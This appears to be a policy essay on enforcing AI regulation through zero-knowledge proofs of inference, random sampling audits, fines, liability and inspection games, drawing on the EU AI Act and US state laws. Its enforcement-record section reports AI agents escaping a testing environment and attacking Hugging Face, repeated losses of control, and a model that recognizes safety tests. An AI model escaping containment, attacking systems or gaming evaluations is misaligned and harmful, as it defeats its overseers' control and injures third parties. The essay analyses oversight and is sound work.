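A company must provide evidence about its models only if a law or contract requires it. As of December 2026, no AI law or harmonized standard appears to require a cryptographic proof about a model. But legislators could create such a requirement using mechanisms already found in product-safety law, and some existing powers could be used to impose one.

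### The approved-model rule as a law

The approved-model rule could become law in much the same form as the insurer's scheme, with a public register of signed commitments and inspectors who demand proofs for answers that users have already received. This takes four provisions:

| Provision | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Legislature | A provider may serve the public only registered models, and must prove this for any answer an inspector selects |
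| Standard | Standards body | "The model" includes hidden instructions and add-ons; forging a proof must take about 2¹²⁸ steps; the provider has 14 days to respond |
| Verification | Authority or accredited body | It tests the model, signs the commitment, keeps the register and checks the proofs |
| Consequence | Legislature | More than four missing proofs in 1,000 create a presumption that the provider broke the rule |

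According to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has since 1985 stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write. This arrangement suits cryptography because experts can replace a broken hash function in a standard without waiting for a new law.

Standards bodies can also be slow. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, found in 2024 that work on the AI Act's standards was behind schedule, partly because the committees struggled to agree on what to write. The regulator should therefore specify anything that may have to change within days, such as the approved version of the verifier program, rather than leave it to the standard.

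The register needs permanent, dated entries, or a provider could later change the record of which model it was allowed to serve. It also needs an emergency procedure, so that a provider that discovers a security flaw does not have to keep serving the flawed model while it waits for approval. The provider could register a commitment to the repaired model at once, start serving that model, and complete the tests within a fixed period.

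### What should a missing proof trigger?

If the verifier program rejects a proof, the regulator doesn't learn why. The provider may have served another model, or its proving software may have crashed or rounded a number differently. The consequence should depend on how likely an innocent explanation is and how much harm a mistake would do.

Refusing market access works best before release. If a company cannot prove that its model passed the required test, it has time to fix its software, and no customer loses a service. After release, regulators would hesitate to cut off a popular service over what might be a bug, and companies would know that.

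A presumption of non-compliance shifts the burden from the regulator to the provider, which has to show through other evidence, such as logs or recomputation, that it ran the approved model. This is reasonable because the provider holds that evidence, but one missing proof should not be enough to trigger the presumption. Suppose one proof in 1,000 fails for innocent reasons, and an inspector requests proofs of 1,000 random answers each month. An honest provider would exceed a limit of four failures in about 0.4 percent of months, or roughly once in 23 years. A provider that used a different model for one answer in 100 would exceed the limit more than 98 percent of the time in any month.

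An investigation is the mildest response and the best one when a single proof is missing, especially after a customer complains. But it takes staff time, and a company that expects a slow investigation may prefer being investigated to producing an incriminating record. A regime could combine all three responses by refusing registration without a proof of the test result, investigating when a proof is missing, and applying a presumption once the failures pass the limit.

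### Room for proofs in the EU AI Act

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system or general-purpose model meets a harmonized standard, authorities must presume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a reason to follow such standards. A standard could accept proofs of inference as evidence that the system in use is the one the company assessed. Companies could still comply by other means, so the proof would be optional.

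A company that ignores the standard does not get this presumption, but nobody may presume that it broke the law. The EU would have to amend the Act for a missing proof to create a presumption of non-compliance.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept a condition in Article 43 that gives some manufacturers a reason to apply standards. Under certain product laws, a manufacturer may assess its own product instead of using an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer has this option only if it has applied harmonized standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. If one of those standards required a proof, the manufacturer would have to supply it or give up self-assessment. Article 42 now also repeats a rule from the EU's cybersecurity law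 for digital products. Under that rule, compliance with the cybersecurity law can count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so evidence prepared for the cybersecurity law can also count under the AI Act.

The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives the standards committees time to add proofs, but they are already late and will probably not want to add an experimental technology.

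The rules on general-purpose models offer a faster route. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendment did not defer them. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, evaluators may request access through the provider's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission must adopt detailed rules for these evaluations.

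Those rules offer the best opportunity in the present Act to introduce cryptographic proof. Evaluators who use a programming interface see only the model the provider has connected to it. The Commission could use the rules to ask the provider for a commitment before the evaluation and for proofs of a sample of answers during and after it. It is less clear that the Commission could insist, because Article 92 lets it request access, and a provider might argue in court that creating a new proof goes further than granting access.

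Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer binding. A provider could offer to supply regular proofs of inference, and the Commission could enforce that offer without a new law or standard. This looks like the quickest route, but it works only if the provider would rather supply proofs than face a stricter measure.

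The amendment gives the AI Office similar powers over most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. The office can make a company's promises binding, appoint outside auditors and order a company to keep data. An order to keep weights and logs would be useful, because a company cannot prove how its model produced an old answer if it has deleted them. The office's inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, but many of the servers that process European users' requests are elsewhere. A proof is easier to obtain across a border than an inspection, because a regulator can check it anywhere.

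### The American testing framework

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

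The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone checks that a company releases the same model the government tested. As an easy first step, the company could publish a commitment when it hands over the model, and the government could later ask for proofs that public answers came from that model. But a company that refused would not be breaking any published rule. The government would have to rely on export controls or on conditions in its own contracts, and neither gives a company a clear standard to meet or an obvious way to contest the result.

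### A trial run on a credit model

Scaramuzza and colleagues worked out how a proof could fit into an ordinary audit. Their software, ZKMLOps, organizes the steps so that a company's engineers can repeat them and change the proof system when necessary. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model.

1. The auditor requests an audit. The bank's staff write down what they will prove, which proof system they will use and what its weaknesses are.
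2. The bank commits to the model and to a set of inputs that the regulator has validated.
3. It proves that the committed model computed a score from one of these inputs.
4. The auditor checks the proof, and the software returns "compliant" or "non compliant".

For a network of about 7,800 parameters trained on German credit data, making the proof took 0.74 seconds on a workstation and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Proving took about 100,000 times as long as running the model, but the model runs in seven millionths of a second, so the audit is still quick. An image classifier with 3.5 million parameters took 7.8 seconds. No bank has used the system yet.

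Even when the result is "compliant", the auditor still has to find out where the approved inputs came from and whether the statement the bank proved is the one the regulator cares about. The proof also applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, which can differ from the original by up to 0.1 percent. That difference might change the decision for an applicant close to the cutoff.

The largest gap is that the bank could prove scores from the approved model while its live service runs another. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. They suggest preventing it with hardware attestation, signed logs or a tamper-evident record of every answer. The approved-model rule protects against it more simply. Inspectors choose from answers customers have already received, so the bank cannot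 prepare special ones for the audit.

### The EU's age-verification app

The EU has already tried to build zero-knowledge proofs into a public system. The Commission has designed an app that lets people prove to a website that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality* reports that the Commission calls the app "completely anonymous" and has urged member states to offer it before the end of 2026.

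The technical specification for the EU's age-verification app, ageverification.dev's *ANNEX B*, sets requirements for a suitable proof scheme. But *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, from the European digital-rights network EDRi, points out that the design does not oblige anyone to use such a scheme. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026) sets out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. In August 2026, the proofs worked only in a closed demonstration version, and the app that people could download did not use them. If a law merely allowed proofs, AI companies could likewise advertise them without supplying them.

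Barnett also reports that a security researcher got around the age check with a simple browser extension, which made the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. The app was not using zero-knowledge proofs, but they can be reused too, because a copy of a valid proof is still valid. A standard for AI would have to tie each proof to a particular answer, date and register entry, so that a company could not submit an old proof for a new answer. ZKMLOps already guards against such reuse by including the details of each audit in the statement the company proves.

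The EFF is more worried that whoever issues the age tokens could track people's use of them, or could give in to a government that wanted to shut someone out of the internet. Good cryptography can stop an issuer from recognizing its own tokens, but an app could still record what its user does. EDRi notes that the design recommends letting the same organization issue the tokens and provide the app.

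An AI register would create a similar concentration of power, because its operator could block a model for political reasons. A large AI company can defend itself better than a person who has lost access to a website, but it would still need written reasons, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The EFF opposes all mandatory age checks, so better proofs would not satisfy it. Proof of compliance with a rule does not show that the rule is good.

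### Duties that call for judgment

Many legal duties use words that do not translate into a predicate. For example, since December 2, 2026, the July amendment has barred companies from marketing an AI system that can foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the amendment's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

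A company could prove that a particular filter checked every image in a sample, or that the filter missed fewer than one in 10,000 test cases. Whether that is reasonable depends on what other filters can do and how much harm the missed images cause. Even the most ambitious proposals leave this decision to people. In *ZKAP*, Radoslavov proposes turning the measurable duties in the AI Act and in an EU cybersecurity law into equations, but excludes concepts such as reasonableness and proportionality. Radoslavov, a lawyer, has filed patent applications for the proposed protocol, which has no prototype and has not been independently reviewed. Public bodies might get free licenses on a case-by-case basis. A standards body should settle licensing terms before it adopts a patented method, because otherwise every regulated company might have to pay the patent's owner.

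The best reply to the objection is to keep the broad duty and use proofs to establish the facts needed to judge compliance. For example, the regulator decides that a miss rate of one in 10,000 is reasonable this year, and the company proves its miss rate. This removes the need to argue about the measurement, though they may still disagree about the limit.

Companies will then design their models to satisfy the predicate and may neglect what it leaves out. Drawing fresh questions after a company has committed to its model prevents the crudest cheating, but the company can still concentrate on the kinds of harm the test covers. The law can reduce this incentive by treating a proof as evidence of one fact, not as a defense against every charge. Article 40 already limits its presumption to the requirements a standard covers. Companies would reasonably complain that they could pass the test and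 still face a penalty. One compromise would be to spare a company from fines if it passed and did not know of the problem, but still order it to fix the model.

### Would small companies be able to comply?

To give the same confidence, a random sample must be about as large for a small provider as for a large one. A thousand proofs a month would cover a tiny share of a popular chatbot's answers but could cover a tenth of a small company's. Even so, computing power is not the main expense, since proving 1,000 short requests at FlashProve's batch speed would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $8.

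The larger burden is the engineering needed to convert a model, run the prover and deal with failed proofs. A big company can spread that cost over far more customers. The simplest solution is to apply the rule only to the most capable models, whose developers are mostly large. The July amendment makes similar allowances for smaller companies, such as simpler technical documents. It also requires companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model to agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access they need to comply. Such an agreement could include the supplier's proofs, so a small company would not have to make its own.

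### Can a court examine a secret proof?

A proof that keeps its evidence secret is awkward to use in court because each side normally gets to examine the other's evidence. *zkML in support of regulatory compliance for AI systems* (2025), a post by Iago Baumann for the Swiss LexTech Institute, argues that courts will need standards for what counts as a valid proof before they can admit one. The lack of standards also affects digital identity, according to Biometric Update's *Complexity, lack of standards holding back confidence in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*.

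Anyone with the public inputs can rerun the verifier program, so the parties can easily check whether the proof passes. The harder disputes are about whether the program has a bug, whether the commitment belongs to the right model and whether the predicate matches the legal duty. Rerunning the program cannot settle these disputes, so a court needs the program's source code, the exact statement that the company proved and the register's records. If doubts remain, the court could appoint an expert to inspect the weights in confidence. A law that made a valid proof conclusive would stop the court from examining these questions, so the proof should count as strong evidence that the other side can rebut.

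A company accused of a violation needs a chance to challenge the verifier's result. The amended AI Act requires the AI Office to send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. The company can see the office's file, on terms that protect business secrets, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. These rights should extend to the verifier program and its error reports. Otherwise a company could be penalized for a rejected proof without being able to show that the regulator's software was at fault.

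The evidence must also remain secure for as long as a case can last. Scaramuzza and colleagues chose a proof system for the bank that a large quantum computer could break, reasoning that the audit would matter for only five to ten years. Under the amended Act, the AI Office has five years after a violation ends to impose a fine, and another five after its decision becomes final to enforce it. With an appeal in between, a case could last longer than the bank's proof remains secure. The regulator should therefore keep a dated receipt for every proof in case the cryptography is later broken.

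## When do fines deter AI developers?

No AI law yet requires a cryptographic proof, so regulators mostly rely on the threat of fines. How well the threat works depends on what a company gains by breaking a rule, how likely the regulator is to find out, and how much the company can lose.

### When a violation pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an article first published in 1968. In this model, people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about its average profit will commit the violation if *G* > *p* × *F*, so the fine has to be at least *G*/*p* to deter it.

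Suppose a developer would gain €500 million by releasing a model before finishing a required safety test, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of catching it. To deter the developer, the fine would have to be at least €5 billion. The EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, so only a company with turnover of at least about €167 billion could face a fine that large.

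| Detection probability | Fine needed to offset a €500 million gain | Turnover at which a 3 percent cap allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | €50 billion | €1.7 trillion |
| 10 percent | €5 billion | €167 billion |
| 50 percent | €1 billion | €33 billion |
| 90 percent | €556 million | €19 billion |

If the company must hand back its gain as well as pay the fine, the fine needed to deter the company falls only to €4.5 billion. The company still keeps the gain in the nine out of ten cases that nobody discovers.

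If only the product of *p* and *F* matters, a government can halve the number of cases it detects, double the fine, and deter just as much while paying for fewer inspectors. Becker adds that fines cost society almost nothing apart from collection, since the money passes from the offender to the public, while prisons need guards and buildings. This reasoning favors rare but enormous fines, although Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. For an AI developer, the more likely limit on a fine is a legal cap or the developer's own lack of money. Once the fine reaches either limit, the regulator can deter more only by catching more violations.

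### The penalties in the AI laws

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the fines for most companies that build or use AI systems, and Article 101 sets those for providers of general-purpose models. The last column of the table applies Becker's formula to the maximum fine.

| Law and violation | Maximum fine | Applies from | Largest gain it offsets at 10 percent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 99, banned practices | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | August 2025 | 0.7 percent of turnover |
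| Article 99, most other duties | €15 million or 3 percent | In stages, until August 2028 | 0.3 percent of turnover |
| Article 99, misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1 percent | August 2025 | 0.1 percent of turnover |
| Article 101, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent | August 2026 | 0.3 percent of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | $100,000 |
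| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | $100,000, then $300,000 |

For a large company, the higher of the two EU amounts applies. Both articles require the authority to weigh factors such as the violation's gravity and duration, so most fines should fall well below the maximum.

Under Article 99, a company that has broken a rule in the 3 percent tier risks a fine of only 1 percent for misleading the authority about it, so lying may cost less than confessing if the lie is likely to succeed. Article 101 mostly avoids this problem because a provider that refuses to provide documents or access to its model faces the same 3 percent cap as one that breaks the underlying rule.

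Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first US law regulating developers of frontier models, and the law firm expects it to shape rules across the country. California can fine developers for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident or ignoring their own safety framework. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum for one violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A fine that small seems unlikely to change a decision about when to release a model, though a public finding that a company had lied about safety might.

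### Larger fines or more frequent ones?

Research on crime suggests that governments should focus more on catching offenders than on raising penalties. *Five Things About Deterrence* (National Institute of Justice, 2016), a US government summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, refines the point by attributing deterrence to the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of what follows. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, and adds that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect whether they break rules.

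Becker noted that people with experience of the courts believed the probability of being fined deters offenders more than the size of the fine. In his model, raising either by 10 percent has the same effect on someone who is indifferent to risk. If the probability matters more, offenders must on balance like taking risks. That may be true of some founders racing to build the most capable AI model, but nobody has measured it.

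Most of this research concerns crimes by individuals, and it may not carry over to companies. A burglar may not know the sentence for burglary, whereas a large AI developer has lawyers who can look up the maximum fine and estimate the odds of paying it. The size of the penalty could therefore matter more to a company than to an individual. But the employee who decides to skip a test does not pay the company's fine, and may worry more about getting caught than about how large the fine is.

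In the best-known corporate cases, the threat of fines did not prevent the violation, but these cases are a biased sample because a violation that a fine prevented never becomes a case. In 2014 General Motors paid $35 million, then the most that US road-safety law allowed, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch on time. That was about two hours of the company's revenue. Some of its staff had known of the fault for around a decade, and a compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths. GM paid a further $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties over its emissions software, but it had sold cars with that software for years before outside researchers tested them on the road.

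Data protection has produced larger fines relative to the size of the company. EU law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover for the most serious violations. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, the largest such fine at the time and about 1 percent of Meta's revenue in the previous year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, obtained a larger penalty in 2019, when Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. That was about 9 percent of a year's revenue, yet the company's share price rose on the day newspapers reported the amount, presumably because investors had feared something worse. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new settlement too, which Meta disputed. We can't tell from these cases how many violations the threat of a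 fine prevented, but they do suggest that a company can afford even a record fine.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A fine punishes a company for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt, while liability makes it pay for the harm it caused. Both are limited because they come afterwards and cannot take more than the company has. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four factors that determine whether a government should rely on liability or set safety rules in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

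The company's ability to pay is the most important of these for catastrophic risks. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

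Suppose an AI developer with assets of €50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing €1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is €1 billion, but the company expects to pay only €50 million because it cannot pay more than it owns. A precaution that costs €30 million and halves the risk would save the public €500 million on average. It would save the company only €25 million, so a company that considered only its profits would not take it.

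This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precautions a court considers reasonable pays nothing. The developer would then spend €30 million to avoid the whole €50 million. Shavell proves that negligence gives the stronger incentive in such cases. But if the precaution cost €60 million, the company would still skip it, even though the public benefit was more than eight times the cost. A court would also need to know which precautions are reasonable, and there is little agreement on this for AI. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that AI developers still have no precaution as clearly effective as the three-point seat belt.

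Insurance could help, since an insurer would charge more for riskier behavior. But a company that can't pay for the full harm has little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward losses that the buyer would never have had to pay for. Even compulsory insurance would improve safety only if the insurer could observe how careful the company was. Otherwise, the company might become less careful because the insurer would pay for the harm.

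Shavell's condition about knowledge usually favors liability, because a developer understands its own model better than the government does and can choose precautions that no legislator would think of. This advantage shrinks when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, because the developer then has no financial reason to study the worst outcomes or to act on what it knows about them.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens liability especially for AI. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the victims may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one. If a model slightly worsens thousands of loan decisions, each applicant may lose too little to sue. The largest disasters could also take years to appear, and the company may have closed by then.

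Administrative cost normally favors liability over regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the cost of supervising them all would be tiny compared with a €1 trillion loss.

For harms of this size, three of the four conditions favor rules set in advance, and the fourth, knowledge, favors liability only weakly. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), using both is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator doesn't know enough about each company, and companies have limited assets or avoid being sued. A rule could require the precautions everyone recognizes, and liability could encourage the company to add those that only it knows about.

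### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine under the AI Act or SB 53. New York cannot impose one until its law takes effect in January. The absence of fines is weak evidence that the laws have failed, since the European Commission gained its power to fine model providers only in August. SB 53 has been in force for longer, and in February a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

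American authorities have instead turned to laws that predate modern AI. The most significant case concerns an attack in July 2026 that lasted about two and a half days, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

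The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, even OpenAI had trouble detecting what its own systems were doing, and an outside regulator must have been less likely to detect it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

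The size of any penalty could depend on how the court counts violations. California's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading assurance to each of a million customers. California courts have taken the broader approach. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A company can therefore face a far larger penalty under an old law with a small fine per violation than under SB 53, but neither the company nor the regulator can predict the amount with much confidence.

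Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the July attack, over ChatGPT's effects on the public, including children, alleging that the company concealed serious risks. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Suing an executive personally gets around the problem that the people who make a company's decisions rarely pay its fines. After the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

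The FTC has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in October (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Eleven days later, on the day Anthropic was pitching its stock-market listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually has to obtain an order or settlement and then show that the company broke it, as it did with Facebook. For now, the investigation itself may be a greater deterrent than a fine, since it takes up executives' time and can unsettle investors whether or not a penalty follows.

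### What fines do well

One advantage of fines over more technical forms of enforcement is that they can punish breaches of duties that nobody could write as a computation. No legislator had foreseen that hundreds of AI agents would break out of a test and attack another company, but a court can still decide whether OpenAI's precautions were unfair to the public or whether its assurances were misleading.

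Regulators can also fine a company without access to its model. They can build a case from emails, witnesses, public statements and the victim's records, so the company doesn't have to install new software or reveal its weights. Most of the agencies, courts and rights of appeal that fines require already exist.

Companies also remain free to find the cheapest way to comply. If a law fines developers for leaking private data, one company might filter its training data while another blocks certain answers, and each can switch when it finds something better. A rule that required a particular filter would give them no reason to look for better methods. Under liability, the state does not even have to estimate the danger in advance, because companies pay for the harm that occurs (Shavell, 2011, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*). A tax on risky activity would need such an estimate, but companies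 would owe it even if nobody sued. Shavell would use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the suits that nobody brings.

Arbel would rather reward developers for safety than punish them for neglecting it, using tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and prizes. Rewards are easier to pass when governments are reluctant to regulate, and they do not depend on a company's ability to pay. But governments need to know which companies deserve them. Arbel reports, for example, that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, then gave the team 1 to 2 percent.

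In Becker's model, rewarding compliance does little to reduce the fine needed for deterrence if companies can collect the reward without complying. Suppose the government offers €100 million to each developer that completes the safety test in the earlier example. If a company can skip the test, claim the money anyway and repay it only if caught, which happens one time in ten, the fine needed to deter it falls from €5 billion to €4.9 billion. If the company could collect the reward only by completing the test, the fine needed would fall to €4 billion.

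## Where does proof enforce better than a fine, and where worse?

Fines and rewards both depend on the regulator finding out who complied. If a company must prove compliance by a set date and submits nothing, the regulator can see that the proof is missing and penalize the company without first finding out whether it complied.

A missing proof helps enforce a rule only if someone acts on it. In 2014 the crypto exchange Kraken began publishing cryptographic evidence that it held its customers' deposits. Its rival FTX never did, and any customer could have noticed, but the omission had no legal consequences. FTX collapsed in 2022 after spending billions of dollars of its customers' money.

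The penalty for a missing proof must be at least as large as the penalty for the violation it might hide. If the fine is €500 million for serving an unapproved model and €1 million for withholding a proof, a guilty company will withhold the proof. Proofs therefore complement fines by making it more likely that a violation is detected and penalized.

A missing proof is stronger evidence of a violation when few honest companies fail to supply one. Suppose 5 companies in 100 break a rule and cannot prove compliance. If software faults stop 2 of the 95 honest companies from producing a proof, 5 of the 7 missing proofs come from violators. If instead 30 honest companies refuse because proofs are too expensive or too likely to leak secrets, only 5 of the 35 missing proofs come from violators. A regulator should make proofs cheap and unlikely to leak secrets before it treats refusal as a sign of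 guilt.

### Proving one answer in 10,000

The approved-model rule is the best case for proof, because a small sample is enough to enforce it against a large violation.

1. Each day, the provider publishes a commitment to a log of all its answers.
2. A random draw selects one answer in 10,000.
3. The provider proves that the approved model produced each selected answer, or faces a penalty.

Proving one answer in 10,000 at FlashProve's overhead of 72 adds 72/10,000, or about 0.7 percent, to the provider's computing costs. Sampling also makes each commitment to the weights last longer. One commitment covers 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec, so at this sampling rate it would be enough for 160 billion answers.

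If the provider secretly uses another model for *k* answers, the draw selects at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᵏ. The table shows the fine, rounded up, that would offset a gain of €500 million at that probability.

| Answers from another model | Detection probability | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percent | €50.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 9.5 percent | €5.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 63 percent | €791 million |
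| 50,000 | 99.3 percent | €504 million |

With the 10 percent detection probability assumed earlier, the fine had to be €5 billion, which fits under the EU's 3 percent cap only if a company's turnover is at least about €167 billion. A fine of €504 million fits for any company with a turnover of about €17 billion or more. A company that released an untested model to everyone and served 10 million answers a day would reach 50,000 answers in about seven minutes.

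Sampling is nearly useless against a provider that switches models for only 100 answers, perhaps to help one customer with something the approved model refuses to do. To catch such a switch 95 percent of the time, the regulator would have to sample about 3 percent of all answers, which would more than triple the computing bill. The regulator would do better to sample 3 percent of only the answers on sensitive subjects. If those make up one answer in 1,000, this would add only about 0.2 percent to the bill, but the provider must not be able to influence which answers count as sensitive.

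These figures assume that the log is complete, since the regulator cannot draw an answer the provider left out. The regulator would need customers' receipts or network taps to establish that. The figures also assume that every exchange fits within FlashProve's 1,024 tokens. If the rule exempts longer conversations, a dishonest provider will switch models in those. The regulator also has to draw each answer independently, not in whole batches.

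Accidental failures also weaken the result. Suppose the provider gives 10 million answers, so the draw selects 1,000, and the law allows four missing proofs because about one in 1,000 fails by accident. A provider that substituted 50,000 answers would exceed the limit only about 71 percent of the time, and the fine would have to be about €700 million, still far below €5 billion. The regulator could undo most of this weakening by investigating each missing proof, for example by recomputing the answer.

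For open models, whose weights are public, a method that takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof may be enough. In CommitLLM, a protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, the provider runs the model on its usual chips, commits cryptographically to what it did and answers audits later. Its developers think zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation for real services, but this objection is weaker if the provider has to prove only one answer in 10,000.

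### Why the sample must be unpredictable

A provider that could predict which answers would be selected for checking would use the approved model for those and any model it liked for the rest. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed one for arms control in 1962.

Suppose an inspection costs the regulator €1 million and prevents €100 million of harm if there is a violation to find. The company gains €50 million from a violation and pays a €500 million fine if an inspection finds it. If the company always complied, the regulator would save money by never inspecting, and then the company would start cheating. In the only stable outcome, both act at random. The regulator inspects 10 percent of the time, so the company gains nothing on average by cheating. The company cheats 1 percent of the time, so the harm an inspection prevents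 on average equals its cost.

If the fine doubles in this game, the regulator needs to inspect only 5 percent of the time, but the company still cheats 1 percent of the time, because that rate depends on the cost of an inspection and the harm it prevents. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the cheating. This is a good argument for spending money on cheaper proofs rather than only raising fines.

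The argument applies to a regulator that decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. A regulator can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If the law sets the rate at 11 percent, every violation loses the company money on average, so a company that cares only about profit will comply. Proofs make this commitment easier to keep because a computer can draw the sample and check the results. The sampling rate should therefore be public, but nobody should know which answers will be sampled until the provider has committed to its log. The two sides can draw the sample jointly, as with the network taps.

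### Four harder cases

| Case | What works best | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safety test | Proof before release, with a fine for releasing without one | About $50 of computing for 6,600 short questions, $23,000 for 3 million | Approving a model that recognizes the test |
| Training run above a threshold | Declarations, inspections and fines now; perhaps proofs later | Staff time now; a projected $15,000 to $25,000 per run for proofs | Missing a capable model trained with less computing |
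| Concealed incident | Evaluators inside the company, and a large fine for concealment | Salaries, and access to the company's secrets | Missing the incident, or being unable to publish it |
| Harm nobody foresaw | Liability and broad legal duties | Little until harm occurs, then long court cases | Compensation that comes too late or is too small |

A company whose model fails a safety test has a reason to hide the result, and a fine works only if someone discovers the failure. If the company must prove that the model passed before releasing it, hiding a failure gains nothing. A fine is then needed only against a company that releases a model without that proof, and everyone can see that release.

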